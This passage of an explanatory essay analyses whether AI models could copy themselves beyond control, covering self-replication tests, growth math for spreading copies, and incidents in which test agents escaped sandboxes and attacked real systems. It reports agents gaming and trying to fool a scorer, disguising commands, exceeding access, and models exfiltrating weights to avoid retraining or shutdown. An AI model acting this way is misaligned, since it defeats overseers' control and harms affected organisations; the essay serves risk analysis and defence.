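The researchers based their network size on a real case, Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices that contained more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, two million would support about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. Together, the devices would have the computing power of only about 40 H100s.

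Forty H100s fit in five ordinary servers. At the price in the table, anyone could rent them for $2,000 to $4,000 a day. An AI with money and a rental account would therefore have little reason to take over two million television boxes for their computing power, but it might do so because no single company could switch them all off.

### The limits of the tests and the year-end forecast

The television boxes ran a model but did not copy it. In the copying test, the machines were simulated and too small to run the agent doing the copying. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that this agent's model ran on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, but the models already installed on the eight machines would have stayed there.

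Access was also unrealistically easy. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The simulated devices accepted commands without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the success rate an upper bound.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to the whole experiment. Nolan quotes him as saying that it "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and nothing stopped them from entering the target machines. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register, a technology news site, made similar objections. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds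 in what models can do.

Kurtzer is right about what the experiments leave out. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the study's own concession of the main point: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Kurtzer's objections matter less for the question of where a model can run. Fifteen cheap computers can run a 26-billion-parameter model whether or not a password is missing.

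So far, only models too large for the devices can complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman put the size limit at about 30 billion parameters and use GLM-5.2 as the standard of ability. Small models have gained 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. If that rate continues, Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

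The researchers call this forecast rough. It is also weak because the index measures general ability, and two models with the same score may differ a good deal at installing software on an unfamiliar machine. GLM-5.2 also succeeded partly because of devices that required no login. A small model that matched its index score in December would have matched a model that could spread under those conditions, and it would still need to get into real devices.

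### What a small copy gives up

The model on the television boxes writes 0.39 tokens a second, so it would write two tokens in a five-second window. Its speed is about 18 words a minute, a speed ratio of 0.12, and a person talks more than eight times as fast. A plan that would take a person eight hours would take this copy nearly three days.

The same plan takes about two minutes on OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which generates text about 1,900 times as fast as the boxes. People think faster than a copy running on the boxes, and they also have larger computers to help them.

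Spreading a large model over more devices would make it very slow and easy to interrupt. Zhou and Freeman's boxes held an average of 1.7 billion parameters each. At that average, a model with five trillion parameters would need about 2,900 boxes, and every token would have to pass through all of them. If the boxes were in different homes and each step between them took 50 milliseconds, network delay alone would add nearly two and a half minutes per token. Losing any one box would interrupt the model until another had loaded the missing part.

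In practice, a copy on household devices has to be a small model, and small models are less capable. Saxton, who writes about AI security, tried one with a billion parameters on the 4-gigabyte computer that helps run Saxton's house. At 4 bits per parameter, the file was 768 megabytes, which would take about six seconds to cross a 1 Gbit/s connection. Saxton wrote three rules for it and listed the three devices that it could operate. The model obeyed the rules, but it took "about a third" to mean 33, and later it reported turning on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist.

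This was one evening's trial of a very small model, and the 9-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's study was clearly much better. But an escaped copy has to carry out a long series of steps with nobody to correct it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. It can recover from some mistakes by trying again, but on slow hardware that may take another day.

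A leading closed model would lose even more this way, because it has no 9-billion-parameter version of itself to send. A distilled student or public model that it put on the television boxes instead would be a different and weaker model.

### Why slow copies could still matter

Once a copy is running somewhere that nobody is watching, it no longer has to finish anything in five seconds, and much of what it might do involves waiting for people anyway. At 0.39 tokens a second, a hundred-word email takes a little under six minutes, so one copy could write about 250 a day. The 133,000 copies in the botnet estimate could write more than 30 million a day, each to a different person and responding to what that person had said. Criminals can already send far more spam than that with ordinary software, but that software doesn't hold a conversation with the people it emails.

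Together those copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, as many words as 15,600 people talking at once. But each copy would be a model with only 26 billion parameters, and none could finish a long line of reasoning quickly. They would be more useful for fraud, or for trying known weaknesses on large numbers of devices, than for problems that have to be solved one step at a time.

A copy could also run on hardware between a television box and a developer's data centre in size, where it would keep much more of its speed than on a television box. *The Closing Window* argues that if a dangerous model's weights became public and the model was small enough for a cluster of chips that no government or company monitors, it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running it. According to the paper, a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit, because the leading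 models are small compared with the amount of hardware in the world. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter needs one eight-chip server, and a model with five trillion at one byte per parameter needs eight such servers. On such servers, the copy could think as fast as the original did on ordinary chips. But someone has to own, power and cool them, and there are far fewer of them than there are television boxes.

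Small models are improving quickly, which weakens the objection that they are not capable enough. Better training can put more ability into the same number of parameters, so a device bought years ago can run the new model as easily as the old one. Better training does much less for speed, because a television box reads its memory no faster after an update. A better model of the same size finishes a task sooner only if it needs fewer tokens or makes fewer mistakes. A copy still needs better hardware to think as fast as the escape argument requires.

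## Tests in which models copied themselves, and how fast copies multiply

Zhou and Freeman tested copying on cheap household devices. Other researchers have tested it on servers, where a copy has the memory and chips it needs to run at full speed. Some gave the model access to a second machine, so it only had to install itself there. Others made it break in first, and let the copies try to copy themselves in turn.

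### Copying to a machine the model can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems, each a different model in the same simple harness. They chose open-weight models so that the copies would not depend on a company's servers. They told each system to replicate itself on a second machine and gave it the credentials for that machine, but no procedure. The system had to work out which files it consisted of, move them, install the necessary software and start everything. The researchers had left some of that software off the list of requirements, so the system also had to notice what was missing.

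Each of the 32 systems had ten attempts, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. An attempt counted only if the model and its harness were both running on the second machine and responded to messages. The two best systems, which used Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times out of ten. A system with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

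OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested stronger models on related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. They also complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check. Scores in this kind of test depend partly on the harness, so it is hard to compare results from different groups.

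The conditions were easy. Both "machines" were containers, sealed-off software environments that behave like separate computers, running on one physical server, so the weights never crossed a real network. A suitable chip was already available for the copy. Agents had 40 minutes, or two hours if the model had more than 30 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues compare this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that an AI is escaping. Even 40 minutes is 480 times as long as a five-second connection window.

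RepliBench, developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the separate abilities that replication requires. It was designed to cover more than moving weights and starting a basic copy, which earlier tests had concentrated on. Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, getting onto new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and staying on machines for long periods. Five leading models of early 2025 did well on many components but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

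*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the score is a poor measure of reliability. The components also have to work in sequence, so the chance of completing all of them is lower still.

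Air and colleagues report that later models succeeded more often on the institute's replication tests, with the success rate rising from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic stopped treating replication as a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

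### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues combined hacking with copying in a study published by Palisade Research in May 2026. They gave an agent the name of a machine with a security weakness, without saying what the weakness was, and told it to break in, install a working model on the machine and check that the model answered.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success rate, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
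|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 16 of 59 |

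The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs. The samples are also small. With 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent, though even 65 percent would be far above Opus 4's rate.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. The 81 percent therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could set up a different model on a machine it had broken into. The test did not involve Anthropic's servers or the security around the Claude weights.

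On these easy targets, nearly all of the rise from 6 to 81 percent came from getting better at moving large files and running unfamiliar software, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy running in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and transferred the weights every time. Developers want their models to improve at this kind of work, so models will probably keep getting better at copying themselves even if nobody trains them to do it.

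In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it started on. In a few, it worked out that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded them from there, though nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The files for Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes and would take 16 minutes to transfer over a 1 Gbit/s connection, so a faster connection alone would not bring the copying time near five seconds.

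Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. In the run that crossed three continents, Qwen3.6-27B made three hops across four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave one instruction at the start, and each copy passed it to the next. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

This was a single successful chain, and most runs failed in repeated tests. Qwen3.5-122B, working from machines that earlier copies had set up, succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. These figures again exclude refusals. The targets had different weaknesses, so the falling rate doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

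Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and was easier to take over completely than a real website would normally be. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had the right chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication on the real internet is probably finding such machines with weaknesses that current open-weight models can exploit, but they did not test how well a model could do this.

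Outside experts were mostly unsurprised. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins recognised the steps as fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", though he found the rate of improvement new. Watkins added that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate this way because it needs too many resources.

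Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is much more worried. He thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down, as Landymore reported in Futurism. For the largest models, Watkins's argument is stronger than Ladish's. The 119 gigabytes that Opus moved are less than a tenth of the "multi-terabyte" weights that Anthropic describes for Mythos Preview. But Watkins's objection offers little reassurance about Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip and succeeded a third of the time.

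### How copies double

A chain in which each copy makes one more copy and stops grows slowly. After three hops there are four copies. If every copy keeps working, including the old ones, the number doubles again and again. After time t, one copy has become

N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, and twenty turn it into about a million.

The doubling time depends on how long an attempt takes and how often it works. Suppose each copy makes one attempt after another, each attempt takes a time c, and a fraction s of them succeed. Every round multiplies the number of copies by 1 + s, so

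T = c / log₂(1 + s)

If each attempt takes 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's range, and 81 percent succeed, the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes. Palisade built a simulator for a similar projection, using its measured times and success rates. The Decoder reports that the simulation reached 13,000 copies of Opus in twelve hours, which also implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes.

| Case | Doubling time | Time for one copy to become about 1,000 |
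|---|---|---|
| Slammer in its first minute | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Palisade's pace, 81% success | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| Palisade's pace, 33% success | 1 hour 48 minutes | 18 hours |
| Palisade's pace, 19% success | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| Palisade's pace, 6% success | 9.6 hours | 4 days |
| Household devices, assumed | 3 days | 30 days |

The three-day figure is an assumption, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies on household devices would take days to double. The Palisade rows are based on the assumptions that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and that targets never run out.

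A model can be quite unreliable and still multiply quickly. Cutting the success rate from 81 percent to 6 percent makes growth about eleven times slower, but one copy still becomes a thousand in four days. Slower attempts matter just as much, because if each attempt took ten times as long, every time in the Palisade rows would be ten times as long too.

The simulator's 9-hour figure applies Opus 4.6's success rate to every copy, but the copies Opus made in the tests were of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19 percent of the time. A population of those copies would take about 30 hours to reach a thousand. Reaching a thousand in 9 hours would require an open-weight model as good at this work as Opus 4.6, or a Claude model that had obtained its own weights. Palisade expects open-weight models to catch up soon, and its tests date from the spring of 2026, so the open-weight rates in the table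 are probably too low for the best models now. A more capable open-weight model may also be larger, in which case fewer machines could run it.

### Why growth slows

Palisade calls its projection an upper limit, and a rough count of the world's chips shows why. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two such chips in the tests. If its copies doubled every 53 minutes, they would occupy all those chips after about 20 hours. Growth at that pace would have to stop much earlier, because nearly all the chips are behind some kind of security.

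It would slow down before it stopped. When half the machines that a worm can take over already hold a copy, about half of its randomly chosen targets are wasted. If K is the number of machines within reach, a standard formula for this kind of growth is

N = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

While there are far fewer copies than machines within reach, the formula gives almost the same answer as simple doubling. With 1,000 machines within reach, ten doubling times produce about 506 copies instead of 1,024, and thirteen produce about 890 instead of 8,192.

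K is the most uncertain number in the calculation. An ordinary worm has a fixed K because it can take over only machines with the particular flaws it was written to exploit. An AI agent may find a different way into each machine, which makes K larger, and a more capable agent increases K further. But each machine must also be able to run the model or reach another machine that can.

Guan and colleagues measured how an AI-driven worm spreads when it can adapt to each target. They built a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. They released one agent into the network in each of 15 seven-day runs. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. On average, the worm spread to 20.4 of the 33 machines, through about five generations of copies.

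The worm took around five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly as the remaining machines proved harder to break into. Starting from one machine, this growth amounts to about four doublings, or one every 30 hours on average, though the worm did not double at a steady rate.

The straight line probably comes from how the researchers supplied computing power. They had 30 chips for 15 networks running at once, so the model answered about ten requests at a time for each network, however far the worm had spread. Each infected machine ran its own copy of the harness, but all the copies shared the same computing capacity for the model, so new copies could add little to the rate of spread. Repeated doubling would require every copy to have its own chips or find spare ones.

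These copies had no model of their own. They sent requests back through the chain of machines that had infected them to the first machine, which passed them to the model. Losing the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to avoid this by setting up its own model wherever it found a suitable chip, but they tested that step separately. Given full access to a new machine, the worm set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. Installing a copy that relied on a model elsewhere worked in 30 of the 32.

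The small model succeeded in only 44 percent of its attempts to take over a machine, and it usually failed because it made a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan. Once it had control, it launched a copy 88 percent of the time, using tools that the researchers had built for the purpose. Later attempts made up for many of the failures, since another copy could return to the same machine and try something else.

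The worm could also use information newer than its model. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. When the agent could read public information about those flaws, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The network made it easy for the worm to spread in some ways, since every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and none ran defensive software. But the researchers gave the worm no way to hide and used a model far from the best available. Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's slow pace to the hundreds of model calls needed for each target. If they are right, faster thinking would speed it up a great deal.

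A worm can also stop for reasons other than a lack of targets. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* cites WannaCry, which caused about a billion dollars of damage in 2017. Its code contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. At Palisade's fastest pace, one copy would have become about 250 in that time.

### Whether models try

Most of these tests measure how far a model can get in copying itself when it is told to and given the tools. The evidence on whether a model would try without being told is mixed.

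The most reassuring evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. The models' measured ability rose twelvefold over the same period, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the lack of attempts. But the institute can report only on the situations it set up, and agents now do many kinds of work that no evaluation reproduces.

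Results differ when researchers give a model a reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

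In a similar test, Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task during which they could discover that a person intended to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself to another machine before it could be shut down, without being told to, so that it could keep pursuing its goal. Urban gave his note-writing machine the same reason for self-preservation, and it seems to lead a real model to copy itself at least some of the time. Because the researchers planted the threat for the agent to find, these trials can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

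*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, tested models under more everyday pressures. The models controlled a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of programs as demand changes. The paper reports that more than half the models attempted self-replication under operational pressure. Starting more copies is a normal way to handle a heavy load on such a system, so these need not have been escape attempts. But an agent with no wish to survive or escape could still start too many copies without anyone having asked for them, which may waste money or crowd out other work.

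In one Anthropic experiment, three instances of the same Claude model worked on a shared program with conflicting goals and ended up releasing self-replicating malware against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Nothing in SecurityWeek's account suggests that the agents copied their own weights, but they did use replication to get an assigned job done. The experiment imitated behaviour that Anthropic says it has already seen in real deployments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will meet one another much more often in shared code and markets, where current safeguards assume oversight at human speed.

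These experiments suggest that current models have no general tendency to copy themselves, but will sometimes do so, or release something that copies itself, when copying would help with a goal they already have. Air and colleagues think this could become more common as developers train agents on longer tasks, which give an agent more reason to stay running and gather resources.

Models also sometimes refuse to copy themselves when told to. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of Palisade's runs at the first hop, in none at the second and in 78 percent at the third. If the refusals at the third hop count as failures, the success rate there falls from 6 percent to about 1 percent. Opus 4.6, the most capable model at this task, refused in only 10 percent of runs. A copy that refuses makes no further copies, so frequent refusals would greatly slow the population's growth. But refusals depended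 heavily on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further.

A person who wants copies to spread can therefore tell the model to copy itself, which it has no motive to do on its own. Watkins expects criminals with AI tools to be a more immediate problem than a model spreading across the internet on its own initiative. They could start cheaply, because Qwen3.6-27B needs only a single rented chip. Each copy in the three-continent chain passed on the original instruction, so the person who started it would not have had to do anything else.

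## How quickly people notice and respond

How far copies can spread depends on how long people take to notice and respond. Before anything stops, a monitoring program has to raise an alert, and someone has to read it, work out what it means and reach a person with the authority to halt the work. Each step can take hours, and at any of them somebody can decide that nothing is wrong. The old argument equates this delay with human reaction time, about a quarter of a second at best, but nobody at an AI company is waiting to shut the system down at the first signal.

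The security company Mandiant reported in the 2025 edition of its annual *M-Trends* that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days, down from 416 days in 2011. Eleven days is about 190,000 times as long as a five-second connection window. The 2024 median was 10 days when an organisation found the intruder itself and 26 when an outsider had to tell it. Mandiant can count only the break-ins that somebody eventually discovered, so the true delay is probably longer.

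### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the models to have no internet access, but the isolation failed, and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models. OpenAI published a timeline of the incident in August.

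The first warning came on 26 May, six weeks before the break-in began, when agents in a training run got onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission. The team also saw agents using an internal server as a kind of message board for one another.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic knocked out the server late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline the same day, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used.

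OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came into use.

The alarms worked, at least in June. The people who responded saw roughly what was going on but mistakenly judged that it could continue, and reading the alerts faster would not have changed that judgment. OpenAI says the significance of the messages between agents was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company concedes early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

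The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. At 16:07 they ran their own commands on one of its machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it still didn't know whose AI was responsible.

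OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity on its own systems, which responders later linked to ExploitGym. The responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine beneath their test environment and created an administrator account. The account lasted until 00:55 the next morning.

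On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an attacker had stolen them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried out the attack.

Stopping everything took longer still, ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the systems and had its whole company looking. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic.

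### 2.7 actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered a log of what the agents did. Its replay page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the total as 17,613 actions. The first was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces. That is 107 hours and 46 minutes, or 6,466 minutes:

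17,613 / 6,466 ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

This is one action every 22 seconds, so a five-second window would contain about a quarter of an action on average. The busiest day was 11 July, for which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The log records an average of about 25 actions per agent over four and a half days. That average reflects the pace of the attack as its victim could observe it, but not how hard any agent worked, because the log leaves out a great deal of what the agents did, including most of their thinking and more than 70,000 messages and files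 on the message board.

A few human hackers could type 2.7 commands a minute, but they would have trouble keeping it up for four and a half days, and more trouble pursuing hundreds of ideas at once. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents kept trying alternatives until they had a route that worked. Hugging Face describes such attacks as running at "machine speed", which is fair if it refers to the number of attempts, but a person could have followed each step of this attack had anyone been watching.

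### What the agents were after

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task found one another while looking for a way to cheat.

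Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so they set out to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

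Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or make them crash, because the results would help the others. That is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, and nothing here resembles a desire to escape. This isn't especially comforting, though, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and over 90 percent of the 533 that were established on the message board joined in anyway.

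OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to copy model weights. But it doesn't say whether its investigators looked for one, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to part of its cloud systems, so the lack of a reported attempt is weaker evidence than an explicit search that found nothing. The agents did leave a small control program on Hugging Face's machines. It checked for new instructions every five seconds, while the models that wrote those instructions stayed on OpenAI's servers.

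Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris Worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its author's control. The Morris Worm copied itself and these agents did not, which is a large difference for the escape argument.

The evidence about motives has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, apparently as small tests of a trick for deceiving the scorer. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, before the agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems.

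### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has had four similar incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each test was a game in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but it had a connection to the open internet by mistake, and in all four incidents it gained unauthorised access to real systems.

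The incidents span seven runs because one model attacked the same target in four of them. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no one at Anthropic stepped in. Even the shortest run was about 7,000 times as long as a five-second window.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
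| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Anthropic found the first three incidents only by going back through its records. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it announced the results on 30 July. The search left out a group of transcripts that also turned out to involve a live connection. In August, staff assembling material for METR found the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

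Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It reports no evidence that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Instead, it blames recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite many signs that it wasn't. In July, Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value, which it now says was a mistake.

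Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. It had examined the January incident much less closely than the other three. The detection times are still easier to trust than the conclusions about motive, because a company has little reason to invent a six-month delay in noticing its own failure.

### The delays side by side

OpenAI has since set much shorter targets. Its new monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which allows up to an hour between detection and the pause.

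| Case | From | To | Delay | Five-second windows in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Discovery in August | At least 6 months | Over 3 million |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | Alert on 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days | 199,000 |
| Median break-in in 2024, from Mandiant | Break-in | Discovery | 11 days | 190,000 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Last logged action, 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days | 41,000 |
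| OpenAI's new target | Detection by a monitor | Pause | Up to 1 hour | 720 |

OpenAI took about as long as the typical victim in Mandiant's files. Hugging Face did much better, even over a weekend.

Whether a delay of days is tolerable depends on how fast copies multiply. At the 9.6-hour doubling time implied by the worst success rate in Palisade's tests, one copy would become 64 in the 2.4 days that Hugging Face took. In OpenAI's 11.5 days, it would become more than 400 million with unlimited hardware, but the hardware would run out first. With the three-day doubling time assumed for household devices, 11.5 days would produce only about 14 copies.

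The last row describes a plan, and its time is measured from when a monitor detects something, so it leaves out any time before that. An hour is also long enough to copy a large model. A 1 Gbit/s connection carries 450 gigabytes in that time, enough for a model with 450 billion parameters at one byte each, or 900 billion at 4 bits each.

### Defences at machine speed

All the delays above involve waiting for people, but a program can cut a connection in milliseconds. Hugging Face already used AI for part of the work of detecting and investigating its break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted through the company's security records and connected the signals that exposed the attack. Other models then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

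Financial markets have had this problem for much longer, because programs there trade with one another in thousandths of a second. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden jumps and crashes. They found 18,520 cases, about 14 per trading day, in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within a second and a half. For comparison, they cited 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster takes to realise that the king is in trouble. Many of the price swings ended before a trader could have realised that they had started.

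The programs were simple and reacted to one another without anything like a plan, so we can't infer much about clever machines from the study. It is still good evidence that in some systems a person watching a screen can't intervene at all.

The best-known success of an automatic defence came in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indexes, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. According to the official inquiry by the two US market regulators, selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then recovered.

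The escape argument also involves five seconds, but here that time helped the defence. The pause covered only the futures contract, and the shares of some individual companies kept falling and sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but there is no obvious equivalent remedy for a file that has already reached a stranger's computer.

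On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes, with no pause to interrupt it. Knight made more than four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff were at their desks the whole time. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the warning arrived in time but people failed to see what it meant. Once trading began, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. An automatic limit on how much the firm could buy would have worked even if nobody understood the fault.

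### What automatic cut-offs cost

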